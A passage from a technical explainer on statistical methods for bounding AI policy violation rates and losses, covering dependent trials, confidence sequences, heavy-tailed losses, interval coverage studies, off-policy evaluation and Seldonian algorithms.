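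A valid fix is to average the losses within each group and treat the averages as the data. If the groups are independent and equal in size, the averages are independent losses between 0 and 1 with mean p, no matter how strongly the trials within a group depend on one another. Every bound for graded losses then applies, with n equal to the number of groups. If the groups differ in size, the same calculation bounds the rate for a randomly chosen group.

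For the clean test, the Kullback-Leibler form applied to the 100 averages gives 3.0%, as expected. If the test shows 5 violations instead, Gaffke's bound is 3.6% when all five come from one prompt and 3.5% when they come from five different prompts, compared with 1.05% for 1,000 independent trials. Using the averages loosens the bound almost as much when the dependence looks weak as when it looks strong, because the proof does not use ρ. A tester with 1,000 runs therefore learns much more from running 1,000 prompts once each than from running 100 prompts ten times each.

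### Overlapping groups

Averaging within groups does not work when the groups overlap. For example, a test might combine each of 50 randomly chosen jailbreak templates (texts meant to get a model to comply) with each of 20 randomly chosen harmful requests. Any two of the 1,000 trials may be dependent if they share a template or a request. Chains of such pairs link every trial to every other, so the tester cannot divide the trials into independent groups.

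Janson (2002), in *Large deviations for sums of partly dependent random variables*, covers this case with a dependency graph. The graph has a point for each trial and a line between any two trials that may depend on each other, so trials with no lines between them are independent. Let χ be the smallest number of such independent sets that together contain all the trials. For losses between 0 and 1,

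P(p̂ ≤ p − ε) ≤ exp(−2nε²/χ).

Janson's theorem uses a fractional version of χ, which is never larger and sometimes smaller.

The proof uses the fact that the overall average is a weighted average of the averages of the χ sets. Because the exponential function is convex, the exponential of the overall average is at most the weighted average of the exponentials of the set averages. The product rule holds within each set, and the proof does not require independence between sets.

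For 100 groups of ten, χ is 10 because each set can take one trial from every group, so the 1,000 trials count as 100. For the templates and requests, χ is at least 50 because the 50 trials that share a request must all go into different sets. Fifty sets are enough, each with all 20 requests paired with 20 different templates, so the 1,000 trials count as only 20. Because the sets are equal in size, the same proof also works for the Kullback-Leibler form, and a test with no failures gives an upper bound of 13.9%.

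Janson points out that the method is likely to be wasteful when the dependence is weak, because it only uses information about where dependence might occur. It also does badly when only a few trials are dependent. *When Janson meets McDiarmid* (2021) considers nine losses, each with range c, where three depend on one another and the other six are independent. Janson's bound is exp(−2t²/(27c²)), because the three dependent losses make χ = 3 and that factor applies to all nine. Adding the three into one loss with range 3c and applying Hoeffding's inequality reduces the 27 to 15. The paper proves a general bound that improves on Janson's in cases like this.

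### Trials that depend on earlier trials

In some tests, a person reads each answer before choosing the next prompt. Each trial may then depend on all earlier ones, so χ equals n and Janson's bound is useless, but martingale methods can still give a bound.

Let pᵢ be the probability of a violation in trial i given everything that happened before it. The difference Xᵢ − pᵢ has an expected value of zero given the past, so the running sum of these differences is a martingale. Hoeffding's lemma applies to each difference conditional on the past. Averaging over the last trial first, then the one before it, and so on replaces the product rule. The result is the Azuma-Hoeffding inequality:

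P(p̂ ≤ p̄ − ε) ≤ exp(−2nε²), where p̄ = (p₁ + … + pₙ)/n.

The right-hand side is the same as for independent trials, but the bound is now on p̄, the average violation rate in the situations this test reached. That can differ greatly from the rate for a new prompt. In the test with 100 prompts run ten times each, the first outcome for a prompt determines the other nine. If the test finds no violations, pᵢ is p for the first run of each prompt and 0 for the rest, so p̄ = p/10. The martingale version of the exact bound gives p̄ ≤ 0.003, so p ≤ 0.030. Mistaking the bound on p̄ for a bound on p would make the upper limit on p ten times too low.

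Freedman's inequality, from 1975, adds variance information in the way that Bernstein's does for independent trials. Let V be the sum of the conditional variances pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). For any v and t > 0,

P(Σ(pᵢ − Xᵢ) ≥ t and V ≤ v) ≤ exp(−t²/(2(v + t/3))).

With v = 10 and δ = 5%, the shortfall t is 8.8 violations for any number of trials. The Azuma-Hoeffding inequality gives 38.7 for 1,000 trials. The condition V ≤ v is part of the event because V depends on how the test unfolds. The tester never observes V, so a limit on it must come from another source.

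### Dependence that fades

Mixing conditions require trials far apart in time to be nearly independent. They suit a system that runs continuously, such as an agent whose memory carries over between tasks. One common measure of dependence, β(g), compares the trials up to some point with those that start g trials later. It is the largest difference, over all events, between the true probability and the probability if the two groups of trials were independent.

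A simple way to use β is to keep only every tenth trial out of 1,000. We can replace the 100 remaining trials with independent ones in 99 steps, and each step changes the probability of any event by at most β(10). If each trial has the same violation rate p, the usual bound for 100 independent trials has an error probability of at most δ + 99β(10). With β(10) = 0.0001, the second term is about 1%, so the tester sets δ to 4% to keep the total at 5%. If none of the 100 trials has a violation, the upper bound on p is 3.2%. More refined methods use all the trials by averaging within blocks. *Probability and moment inequalities for sums of weakly dependent random variables* gives Bernstein-type inequalities under weaker conditions than mixing.

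However, β is unknown. A system that changes its behaviour once in 100,000 trials has strong long-range dependence, but 1,000 consecutive trials will almost always look uniform. Theoretical papers usually assume the condition they need. In *Sparsity Is Necessary*, Majumdar (2026) studies agents that choose among many tools, acknowledges that their interaction data are generally not i.i.d., and then assumes a martingale or mixing condition strong enough to give the required concentration. This assumption is reasonable in a theorem about learning, but a safety report that relies on it needs evidence that it holds.

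### Stopping when the result looks good

To certify a violation rate of at most 1% at δ = 5%, the exact method requires 299 trials with no violations, 473 with one, 628 with two, 773 with three or 913 with four. Each of these plans is valid if the tester chooses it in advance. If the tester instead checks the result after every trial and stops at the first pass, a policy with a true rate just above 1% passes at 299 trials about 5% of the time. It can also pass later, which adds 2.6% at 473 trials, 1.8% at 628, 1.4% at 773 and 1.1% at 913. The total is about 12%, more than twice the allowed error probability.

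The problem gets worse as the test continues. By the law of the iterated logarithm, the average of n trials strays from its expected value by nearly √(2 ln ln n) standard errors infinitely often, but a fixed-n bound allows for only about 1.6 standard errors at δ = 5%. If the tester keeps going, the bound will therefore eventually fall below the true violation rate, provided that rate is strictly between 0 and 1.

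A confidence sequence solves this problem. It is a series of upper bounds u₁, u₂, … such that

P(uₙ ≥ p for every n ≥ 1) ≥ 1 − δ.

*Confidence Horizons* (2026) explains that a confidence sequence differs from an ordinary confidence bound by putting "for every n" inside the probability, so that all the bounds hold together. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, show that this is equivalent to validity at every stopping time, whatever rule the tester uses to stop. The tester can also report the lowest bound reached so far.

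The union bound gives a confidence sequence almost immediately. At each n, the tester computes the exact bound with error probability δ/(n(n + 1)) instead of δ. Since

1/(n(n + 1)) = 1/n − 1/(n + 1),

the terms cancel in pairs, and the error probabilities over all n add up to exactly δ. After 1,000 clean trials, the bound is 1.67%, compared with 0.30% for a fixed n. The correction is about the same as for choosing the best of a million policies, because n(n + 1) is about a million.

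This is wasteful because the result after 1,000 trials is almost the same as the result after 999, but the union bound uses a separate share of δ for each. A tester who checks only after 125 trials and then each time the number of trials doubles can use δ/(k(k + 1)) at the k-th check. The fourth check, after 1,000 clean trials, then gives a bound of 0.60%.

### Ville's inequality

Ville's inequality, which also underlies the betting bounds, avoids charging for each check separately. Let M₁, M₂, … be a sequence of non-negative values that starts from 1 and whose expected next value, given the past, is never more than its present value. Such a sequence is a non-negative supermartingale. Then

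P(Mₙ ≥ 1/δ for some n) ≤ δ.

We can see why by treating Mₙ as a gambler's money in a fair or unfavourable game. The gambler stops as soon as the money reaches 1/δ, or after N rounds if it hasn't by then. No stopping rule can make such a game favourable, so the expected money at the end is at most 1. The expected money is also at least 1/δ times the probability of having reached 1/δ, so that probability is at most δ. This holds for every N, so it also holds without a limit on the number of rounds.

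The Cramér-Chernoff method already contains a suitable sequence. For any fixed λ > 0 and losses between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's lemma implies that

exp(λ Σ(p − Xᵢ) − λ²n/8)

is a supermartingale. By Ville's inequality, with probability at least 1 − δ,

p ≤ p̂ + ln(1/δ)/(λn) + λ/8 for every n.

If the tester chooses λ = 0.155, which is the best value for n = 1,000, the margin after 1,000 trials is 0.0387. This is exactly Hoeffding's margin for a fixed n, so a tester who plans 1,000 trials and would otherwise use Hoeffding's inequality can gain the option to stop early or late without widening the margin at 1,000 trials. The margin is wider than Hoeffding's at other sample sizes. After 10,000 trials it is 0.0213, compared with Hoeffding's 0.0122, and it never falls below 0.0194 however many trials are run.

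Howard and colleagues combine many such bounds into one whose margin shrinks to zero. They divide the trials into periods that each end at twice the number of trials of the one before, tune λ to each period and divide δ among the periods. By trial n, only about log₂ n periods have begun, so the union bound adds a term that grows like ln ln n. For losses between 0 and 1, one version of their result is

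p ≤ p̂ + 0.85 √((ln ln(2n) + 0.72 ln(5.2/δ))/n) for every n.

At δ = 5%, the margin is 0.062 after 1,000 trials and 0.0021 after a million. Hoeffding's margins for a fixed n are 0.039 and 0.0012. If the tester instead used Hoeffding's inequality with δ/(n(n + 1)), the margins would be 0.092 and 0.0039. The law of the iterated logarithm rules out a margin that shrinks faster than √(ln ln n/n), though the constants can improve.

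Howard and colleagues recommend this formula only when a simple expression is essential. In practice they prefer mixtures, which average many supermartingales with different values of λ. The average is also a supermartingale, so Ville's inequality still applies.

For 0/1 losses, a mixture can be described as a bet. To test a candidate violation rate m, a gambler spreads 1 unit of money over alternative rates q. Each violation multiplies the money on q by q/m, and each harmless answer multiplies it by (1 − q)/(1 − m). If m is the true rate, every part of the bet is fair, so the gambler can rule out m once the total reaches 1/δ, as with the betting bounds.

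The bounds depend on how the money is spread across the possible rates. The table compares an even spread from 0 to 1 with a Beta(1, 99) distribution, which has a mean of 1% and puts most of the money on low rates. All the bounds use δ = 5%.

| Method | No violations in 1,000 | 5 violations in 1,000 | Valid at any stopping time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact bound, fixed n | 0.30% | 1.05% | no |
| Exact bound with δ/(n(n + 1)) | 1.67% | 2.87% | yes |
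| Mixture, even spread | 0.99% | 2.00% | yes |
| Mixture, Beta(1, 99) | 0.54% | 1.44% | yes |

With the Beta(1, 99) mixture, the freedom to stop at any time raises the bound for 5 violations by a little over a third. The tester must choose the spread before the test. Howard and colleagues stress that tightening any confidence sequence at some sample sizes loosens it at others. They find that a well-chosen mixture stays within a factor of two of the normal approximation's width across five orders of magnitude in sample size.

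These methods don't require independent trials either. Howard and colleagues note that their setup allows the expected loss to change from trial to trial and depend on the past. The sequence then bounds p̄, the average conditional rate.

### Why an unbounded loss has no upper bound

When a test measures harm in dollars, the loss may have no upper limit. The test can then easily miss a rare, enormous loss, such as 10 million dollars in one trial out of 10,000, and a better statistical method cannot fix this.

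Suppose some method reports a finite upper bound of u dollars on the expected loss after 1,000 trials without a loss. A policy that loses 10,000 × (u + 1) dollars in one trial out of 10,000 and nothing otherwise has an expected loss of u + 1 dollars, which is above the bound. Since 90% of its 1,000-trial tests show no loss, the method is wrong at least 90% of the time. Making the loss rarer and larger brings the error probability as close to 100% as we like. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards (extended version)* (2024) uses the same construction to show that simulation cannot bound an expected reward without further assumptions.

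Bahadur and Savage (1956), in *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems*, proved a much more general result. It applies to any family of distributions in which every distribution has a finite mean, every real number is the mean of at least one distribution, and any mixture of two distributions is also in the family. Romano and Wolf (2000), in *Finite sample nonparametric inference and large sample efficiency*, state the consequence for confidence intervals. If an interval is certain to be finite for even one distribution in the family, its coverage comes arbitrarily close to zero for others. This is true even if every distribution in the family has finite moments of all orders.

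The proof takes a distribution P and constructs a mixture G that draws from P with probability 1 − 1/j and from another distribution H with probability 1/j. All n draws from G come from P with probability (1 − 1/j)ⁿ, which is close to 1 when j is large. But we can still give G any mean we want by choosing the mean of H. Data from G therefore almost always look like data from P, even when the two means are far apart.

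*Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems* (Chen, 2023) gives a version of the theorem for one-sided bounds, so a safety tester gains nothing by giving up the lower limit. The theorem also covers sequential sampling, in which the tester decides after each trial whether to continue, so a longer test does not help either. The lecture note *uniformity topics* gives the version for hypothesis tests. If a test of the mean rejects a true hypothesis with probability at most δ, it also rejects a false one with probability at most δ, so it is no more powerful than a test that ignores the data and rejects at random with probability δ.

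When losses are non-negative but unbounded, test data alone can give a lower bound on the expected loss but not an upper one, so they can show that a policy is too costly but not that its expected loss is acceptable. To test whether the expected loss is m, a gambler can place bets in which each loss X multiplies the gambler's money by 1 + ν(X/m − 1), with a stake ν between 0 and 1. The money never becomes negative, and the game is fair if m is right. With ν = 0.001, a single loss of 10 million dollars in 1,000 trials is enough to show, at δ = 5%, that the expected loss is at least 187 dollars. *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests* (2026) develops tests that assume only non-negative data and a claimed mean, and that allow infinite variance.

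A known range removes the obstacle, as *Empirical Bernstein and betting confidence intervals for randomized quasi-Monte Carlo* (2025) points out. Romano and Wolf construct an interval for losses between 0 and 1 that is valid at every n and becomes as short as the normal approximation's as n grows. But the calculation has to use the range. They show that even when the range is known, bootstrap intervals, which estimate uncertainty by resampling the data, can have coverage near zero, because resampling a test with no losses produces only tests with no losses.

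### Thresholds and clipping

The simplest way to handle unbounded losses is to pick a threshold, such as 100,000 dollars, and count any larger loss as a violation. The 0/1 bounds then apply with no new assumption. If 1,000 trials produce no violation, the probability that a trial loses more than 100,000 dollars is at most 0.30%, at 95% confidence, but the bound does not limit how large such a loss can be.

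The threshold can even be the largest loss in the test. If more than a share u of all trials exceed some level, the chance that none of n trials exceeds it is less than (1 − u)ⁿ. With n = 1,000, the true rate of losses above the largest observed loss is therefore at most 0.30%, again at 95% confidence. A related exercise in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* shows that the next observation lies between the smallest and largest of n earlier ones with probability at least 1 − 2/(n + 1), whatever the distribution. Rare extreme values can dominate a mean but barely affect such statements about ranks.

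Clipping keeps more information about the size of the losses. The tester replaces every loss above a cap with the cap itself and bounds the expected clipped loss. With a cap of 1 million dollars, 1,000 loss-free trials give a bound of 2,991 dollars. But clipping can only lower the expected loss, so this is not a bound on the expected loss before clipping. For the policy that loses 10 million dollars once in 10,000 trials, the expected loss is 1,000 dollars before clipping and 100 dollars after. Importance weights, which adjust for a difference between the tested distribution and the one of interest, raise the same problem because a few of them can be very large.

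The cap becomes exact if the system enforces it. If an agent's account cannot spend more than 10,000 dollars on a task, and that is the only way it can lose money, then 1,000 loss-free tasks bound the expected loss at 29.91 dollars. An enforced cap is usually better than a statistical assumption, because engineers can inspect it.

### Assumptions about moments

Without a hard limit, the tester can assume a limit on the expected squared loss. If E[X²] ≤ B and the losses are non-negative, the lower-tail inequality exp(−t²/(2v)) from the Cramér-Chernoff method gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

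E[X] ≤ average observed loss + √(2B ln(1/δ)/n).

For the same policy, E[X²] is 10^10. A tester who knows this can report an upper bound on the expected loss of about 7,740 dollars after 1,000 loss-free trials. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives a tighter bound. It shows that E[X] ≤ √(E[X²] × P(X > 0)), and P(X > 0) is at most 0.00299 with 95% confidence, so the bound falls to about 5,470 dollars. No method can do better under this assumption, because a policy that loses 1.83 million dollars in 0.299% of trials has this expected loss and still shows no loss in 5% of 1,000-trial tests.

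The ordinary average works well here because non-negative losses cannot pull it far below its expected value. It is less reliable when outcomes can be gains. A trading agent might make one enormous profit that makes its average loss look far too low. If the tester knows only that the standard deviation is at most σ, Chebyshev's inequality gives a margin of σ/√(nδ), which grows quickly as δ shrinks.

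Robust estimators reduce this dependence on δ. *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions* (Lugosi and Mendelson, 2019) surveys several that achieve sub-Gaussian accuracy on heavy-tailed data. Median-of-means divides the trials into k groups, averages each group and takes the median of the averages. *$\ell_1$-regression with Heavy-tailed Distributions* (2018) traces this method to Nemirovski and Yudin in 1983.

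The proof uses only two inequalities from the bounded case. By Chebyshev's inequality, each group average is within 2σ√(k/n) of the true mean with probability at least 3/4. The median can be farther away only if at least half of the group averages are too. By Hoeffding's inequality, this has probability at most exp(−k/8), so 24 groups are enough for δ = 5%.

Catoni's estimator, from 2012, uses all the trials together but limits the influence of extreme ones. It is the value θ that solves

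Σ φ(a(Xᵢ − θ)) = 0, where φ(x) = ln(1 + x + x²/2) for x ≥ 0 and φ(−x) = −φ(x).

The scale a depends on σ, n and δ. Because φ grows only logarithmically, exp(φ(x)) is at most 1 + x + x²/2. The expected value of this upper bound depends only on the mean and variance of X, so the Cramér-Chernoff method works even when the moment generating function of X is infinite. *Optimal Linear Regression Without a Variance* (2026) describes the result as exponential-type deviation bounds under weak moment assumptions. For large n, the margin is close to σ√(2 ln(1/δ)/n), the same as the Cramér-Chernoff margin for normal data.

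The table gives the margins for 1,000 trials and σ = 100,000 dollars.

| Estimator | δ = 5% | δ = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Average, with Chebyshev's inequality | $14,100 | $100,000 |
| Median-of-means | $31,600 | $48,500 |
| Catoni | $7,800 | $11,800 |

With these constants, median-of-means is worse than the ordinary average at δ = 5% and better only when δ is below about 0.6%. It has the advantage that the estimate can be computed without knowing σ, although the margin cannot.

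Another drawback of median-of-means for safety is that a single very large loss may not affect the estimate. If one trial in 1,000 loses 10 million dollars and the rest lose nothing, only one group average changes, so the estimate is still zero and the upper bound is the same as if the loss had never happened. The bound is valid if σ is at most 100,000 dollars, but most readers would consider the 10 million dollar loss the main finding of the test.

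The tester can combine robust estimation with early stopping. Wang and Ramdas (2022), in *Catoni-style confidence sequences for heavy-tailed mean estimation*, construct confidence sequences that need only a known upper bound on the variance. In practice, the best of their three methods performs nearly as well as the leading methods for sub-Gaussian data. They also cover infinite variance, using a bound on a lower-order moment instead.

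All these methods replace a limit on the loss with a limit on one of its moments, which also has to come from outside the test. Chen notes that Bahadur and Savage's argument applies to the variance too, so no finite sample can give a reliable upper bound on it without further restrictions. The 1,000 loss-free trials are equally consistent with a standard deviation of zero, 100,000 dollars or 100 million dollars, if the large losses are rare enough.

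## Tests of the bounds where the true rate is known

A theorem guarantees a bound's coverage only under its assumptions, and an approximate bound has no guaranteed coverage at any particular sample size. Researchers can test both kinds of bound when they know the true violation rate, either because they chose it or because they can compute it. They generate many datasets, calculate a bound from each, and count how many are wrong.

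Tests also need to measure how loose the bounds are, since an upper bound of 100% is never wrong. Bowyer and colleagues tried intervals based on Student's t distribution for the difference in accuracy between two language models. The intervals had better coverage than the normal approximation, but with very few questions they were more than 100 percentage points wide.

The precision of such a check depends on the number of datasets. If a method is wrong exactly 5% of the time, its observed error rate will usually be between 4.7% and 5.3% over 20,000 independent datasets, but could easily be anywhere from 1% to 9% over 100.

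### Simulated language model evaluations

Bowyer and colleagues simulated tests of a model's accuracy, which is statistically the same problem as bounding a violation rate. They drew 100 true accuracies uniformly between 0 and 1. For each accuracy, they generated 200 datasets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), 80,000 in all. From every dataset they computed two-sided intervals at 100 confidence levels between 80% and 99.5%. They repeated the experiment with five random seeds, and the standard error of the measured coverage was about 0.1 percentage points or less.

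One study compared five methods: the normal approximation, the bootstrap with 10,000 resamples, a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior, the exact Clopper-Pearson interval, and Edwin Wilson's 1927 interval. With 100 questions, the normal approximation's 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, so they missed it one and a half times as often as they should have. The bootstrap's coverage was also too low. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to the stated level at every sample size, and Clopper-Pearson exceeded it.

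The same problems appear on real benchmarks. On a tool-use test with 20 questions and a mathematics competition with 15, some of the normal intervals extended below 0% or above 100%, and others shrank to a single point.

The 92.5% figure is an average over true accuracies from 0 to 1, and coverage is much worse near the ends of that range. With a true violation rate of 1% and 100 trials, the normal approximation covers the true rate only 63% of the time, because its interval has zero width when the trials produce no violations. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals cover it 92% of the time, and Clopper-Pearson covers it 98% of the time.

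In a second experiment, the questions came in clusters, as when a reading test has several questions about one passage. Each cluster had its own accuracy, drawn from a Beta(dθ, d(1 − θ)) distribution around the overall accuracy θ. The correlation between two answers in the same cluster is 1/(1 + d), so a small d means strong dependence. The usual remedy is a clustered standard error, which adds the observed covariances within clusters to the variance, but it still gave poor coverage in small tests, as did every method that ignored the clusters. Only a Bayesian model with the same cluster structure had the right coverage at all sample sizes.

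That model had an advantage because it assumed the same distributions that generated the data. It also did well when Bowyer and colleagues used fixed values of θ, but they still drew d from the distribution the model assumed. They know of no readily available non-Bayesian method designed for such data. Averaging the scores within each cluster, as for repeated prompts, would still give a valid bound, though often a very wide one.

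The normal approximation also performed poorly in small tests that compared two models, whether on separate questions or on the same ones. This matters for claims that a new model is no more dangerous than the old one.

### Average coverage or coverage at every rate

Bowyer and colleagues prefer Wilson or Bayesian intervals to Clopper-Pearson, which they consider too wide. But their main experiment is weak evidence for the Bayesian method because it drew the true accuracies from the same uniform distribution that the method used as its prior. This guarantees that a 95% Bayesian interval has an average coverage of exactly 95%.

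They therefore repeated the test with other distributions and with true accuracies fixed at 50%, 80% and 95%. When the prior did not match, the Bayesian intervals tended to be too wide in small tests, which is a fairly harmless error. But even 95% accuracy means a 5% violation rate, much higher than the rates most safety claims concern.

*CORE-RL* uses Clopper-Pearson because its coverage is at least the stated level at every sample size and every true failure rate. This is the better standard for a safety claim because a developer tests one policy with one true rate, and lower error at other rates doesn't help if the method is wrong too often at that one.

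The Wilson interval can miss its stated level near zero because it still relies on a normal approximation. It contains every rate p for which

|p̂ − p| ≤ z√(p(1 − p)/n).

The Wilson interval calculates the standard error from the candidate rate p instead of the observed rate p̂, so the interval does not have zero width when a test produces no failures. After n trials with no failures (p̂ = 0), the upper limit is z²/(n + z²), where z = 1.645 for a one-sided bound at δ = 5%.

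The table gives the upper bound after a clean test. The number in parentheses is the chance of a clean test when the true rate equals that bound. If the true rate is slightly higher, the method is wrong this often.

| Method | 10 trials | 100 trials | 1,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | 21.3% (9.1%) | 2.63% (6.9%) | 0.270% (6.7%) |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 23.8% (6.6%) | 2.92% (5.2%) | 0.299% (5.0%) |
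| Clopper-Pearson | 25.9% (5.0%) | 2.95% (5.0%) | 0.299% (5.0%) |

The Bayesian bound equals the Clopper-Pearson bound for a test with one additional harmless answer, so the choice between them hardly matters with 1,000 trials. Wilson's bound is lower, but it falls below the true rate more often. Certifying a rate of 1% takes 268 clean trials with Wilson's bound and 299 with Clopper-Pearson. However, a policy with a true rate of 1% passes the 268-trial test 6.8% of the time, and saving 31 trials is rarely a good reason to give up the guarantee.

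### Evaluating a policy without running it

All of these methods require the tester to run the policy, which may be too dangerous if the policy is new. If the developer has records from an older policy that behaved acceptably, off-policy evaluation can use them to estimate how the new policy would perform.

A record, or trajectory, lists the situations s₁, …, s_T that the old policy encountered and the actions a₁, …, a_T that it took. Its importance weight is

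w = [π_new(a₁|s₁)/π_old(a₁|s₁)] × … × [π_new(a_T|s_T)/π_old(a_T|s_T)],

where π(a|s) is the probability that a policy takes action a in situation s. If R is the score of the trajectory, then

E_old[w × R] = E_new[R].

This holds because the left-hand side is a sum over trajectories, where each term is the trajectory's probability under the old policy multiplied by w and R. The weight w is the trajectory's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one, so the old probability cancels and the new one remains. The probabilities of the environment's responses to actions are the same for both policies, so they cancel in w and the tester does not need to know them.

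The weights can vary enormously because they are products. Suppose the old policy chooses between actions A and B with equal probability at each of 20 steps, while the new policy chooses A 90% of the time. Each A multiplies the weight by 1.8, and each B multiplies it by 0.2. The average weight is 1, but a trajectory with ten of each action has a weight of about 0.00004. About one in a million of the old policy's trajectories consists entirely of A, and its weight is about 127,000. The standard deviation is about 141, so the average weight of 100,000 trajectories has a standard error of about 0.45.

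In a more extreme case from *High-Confidence Off-Policy (or Counterfactual) Variance Estimation* (2021), the old policy takes every action with a probability of just over 0.1. The weighted score of a ten-step trajectory can then be close to 10^10, even though the unweighted score is at most 1. According to *Policy Optimization via Importance Sampling* (2018), weights can have heavy tails even when both policies choose actions from normal distributions. This makes Bernstein's inequality hard to apply, so the paper uses a bound similar to Chebyshev's that needs only a finite variance.

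Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, found a way to get a useful lower bound on performance. They clip every weighted score at a threshold c. Since clipping can only lower the expected value, a lower bound on the clipped average is also a lower bound on the true performance. The empirical Bernstein inequality then gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

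E_new[R] ≥ Ȳ − √(2V ln(2/δ)/n) − 7c ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1)),

where Ȳ and V are the mean and sample variance of the clipped scores. A large c makes the last term large, while a small c removes too much of the average. The threshold must not depend on the data used for the bound, so they choose it with one twentieth of the trajectories and compute the bound from the rest.

The test used a simplified version of mountain car, a standard simulated problem in which an underpowered car must climb a hill. The data were 100,000 trajectories of 20 steps each. The largest possible weighted score was over a billion, but the largest observed was about 316 and the average was 0.191. The 95% lower bounds were as follows.

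| Method | Lower bound on performance |
|---|---|
| Hoeffding | −5,831,000 |
| Empirical Bernstein, no clipping | −129,703 |
| Anderson | 0.055 |
| Clipping | 0.154 |

The first two bounds depend on the largest possible score. Anderson's inequality depends on the largest observed score instead, but it requires all the data to come from a single old policy. Since performance is never below zero, only the last two bounds are informative.

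The tester can get an upper bound on the rate of harm by subtracting a lower bound on the rate of harmless outcomes from 1, but not by clipping the harmful outcomes. If the new policy takes actions that the old one never took, their harmless outcomes are missing from the data, so the calculation in effect counts them as violations. The result is valid but usually too loose for rare violations. To certify a violation rate of 1%, the lower bound on the harmless rate must reach 99%, so clipping and statistical uncertainty can together lower it by at most 1 percentage point. In the mountain car test, the bound was 19% below the average.

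The physics of a simulated car are also fixed, and the simulator records the exact probability of every action. Real records may not include those probabilities, and people's behaviour changes over time. *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* (Theocharous, Chandak and colleagues, 2020) lists seasonal changes and trends among the main obstacles to using these methods in marketing.

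### Seldonian algorithms

Computing a bound on a policy's performance can also be the last step of training. The algorithm in *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh) returns a policy whose performance is below a user-chosen minimum with probability at most δ. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, 2017) extends the idea to any undesirable behaviour that the user can measure. It calls such algorithms Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels.

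The user supplies a function g that is positive when a policy is unacceptable. If a(D) is the policy that the algorithm returns from data D, the requirement is

P(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ.

A typical Seldonian algorithm works in three steps:

1. It divides the data into two parts and uses the first to find a candidate policy that performs well and seems likely to pass the safety test.
2. It uses the second part to compute an upper bound on g for that candidate.
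3. If the bound is zero or less, it returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found".

Like any held-out set, the second part is valid for one use, so the algorithm has to stop after "No Solution Found".

With δ = 5%, more than 5% of the policies the algorithm returns may still be unacceptable, because it may return nothing on most runs. The guarantee also does not limit how often an acceptable policy causes harm. That depends on how the user defined g.

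The best-known results come from *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, published in *Science* in 2019 by Thomas and five co-authors, who describe them on UMass Amherst's *AI Safety* site. One task was to predict the grades of 43,303 university students from their entrance exam scores. Three standard methods produced average errors that differed between men and women by about 0.3 grade points on a four-point scale, to women's disadvantage. Two versions of a Seldonian algorithm had to keep the difference within 0.05 points with δ = 5%, and both did so without ever returning "No Solution Found". A related task was to predict whether a student's average would exceed 3.0, under five definitions of fairness. Each of the competing algorithms, including two designed for fairness, badly violated at least one definition.

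The other main example was an insulin pump controller for people with type 1 diabetes. The constraint was that a new policy must not increase hypoglycemia (dangerously low blood sugar). According to the 2017 preprint, the Seldonian algorithm never violated this constraint in 200 trials on a detailed simulator of human metabolism, and it could improve on the initial policy with three to six months of data. A standard algorithm often made hypoglycemia more common, even though its objective penalized hypoglycemia.

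No errors in 200 trials gives a 95% upper bound of 1.5% on the algorithm's error rate, but only for simulated patients like those in the test. If the simulator omits something about real patients, such as how illness affects their blood sugar, more simulated trials will not reveal it. Stanford News (2019) reported that the group was not ready to test the algorithm on people.

### Trading the guarantee for less data

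The student experiment did not have a strict finite-sample guarantee. The preprint says that its algorithms met the limit with "approximately 95% probability". These algorithms are quasi-Seldonian, meaning they have the same structure as Seldonian algorithms but use an approximate bound in the safety test, such as one from Student's t-test or the bootstrap.

A normal approximation can need far less data than a strict bound. Suppose half the students are women, prediction errors can range from −4 to 4 points with a standard deviation of 0.8, and the observed difference between the groups is zero. To show with 95% confidence that the true difference is at most 0.05 points, the safety test would need roughly 4,000 students with a normal approximation, 34,000 with the empirical Bernstein inequality and 189,000 with Hoeffding's. With 43,303 students, a strict guarantee might have been possible,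 but an application with a tenth of the data would need the approximation. The difference can be even greater for off-policy evaluation. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) says that strict bounds can require prohibitive amounts of data in fields such as robotics.

Theocharous and colleagues measured the error rates of the strict and approximate methods on samples from a gamma distribution with a known mean of 100. They computed a 95% lower bound on the mean from between 20 and 2,000 samples, and repeated this 100,000 times. The strict bound, which uses clipping, never exceeded the true mean but was very loose. The t-test's error rate was below 5% in small samples and approached 5% in larger ones. The error rate of a corrected bootstrap stayed close to 5% at all sample sizes. The researchers call the two approximate methods "semi-safe".

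This test probably makes the approximations look better than they are. The gamma distribution has a standard deviation of 71, less than its mean, while the weights in the 20-step example have a standard deviation 141 times their mean. When large values are rare, a sample that misses them has an average that is too low, which makes a lower bound on performance cautious but an upper bound on harm too optimistic.

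Quasi-Seldonian methods are reasonable when data are scarce, the outcomes are not too skewed and mistakes are reversible. They are a poor choice when the possible harms are rare and severe. HC-RLHF is a later Seldonian method for training language models on human preferences.

### Limiting the policy itself

Clipping importance weights leaves the new policy unchanged and makes the bound cautious. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, limit the policy instead. They start with a safe policy and an optimized one, and build a compromise:

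π_β(a|x) is proportional to min(π_new(a|x), β × π_safe(a|x)).

Suppose the safe policy gives a risky answer 1% of the time and the optimized policy does so 50% of the time. With β = 2, the risky answer gets the smaller of 0.50 and 2 × 0.01, which is 0.02, and the harmless answer gets 0.50. After rescaling these to add up to 1, the compromise policy gives the risky answer 3.8% of the time. A larger β moves it toward the optimized policy, and a small enough β returns the safe one.

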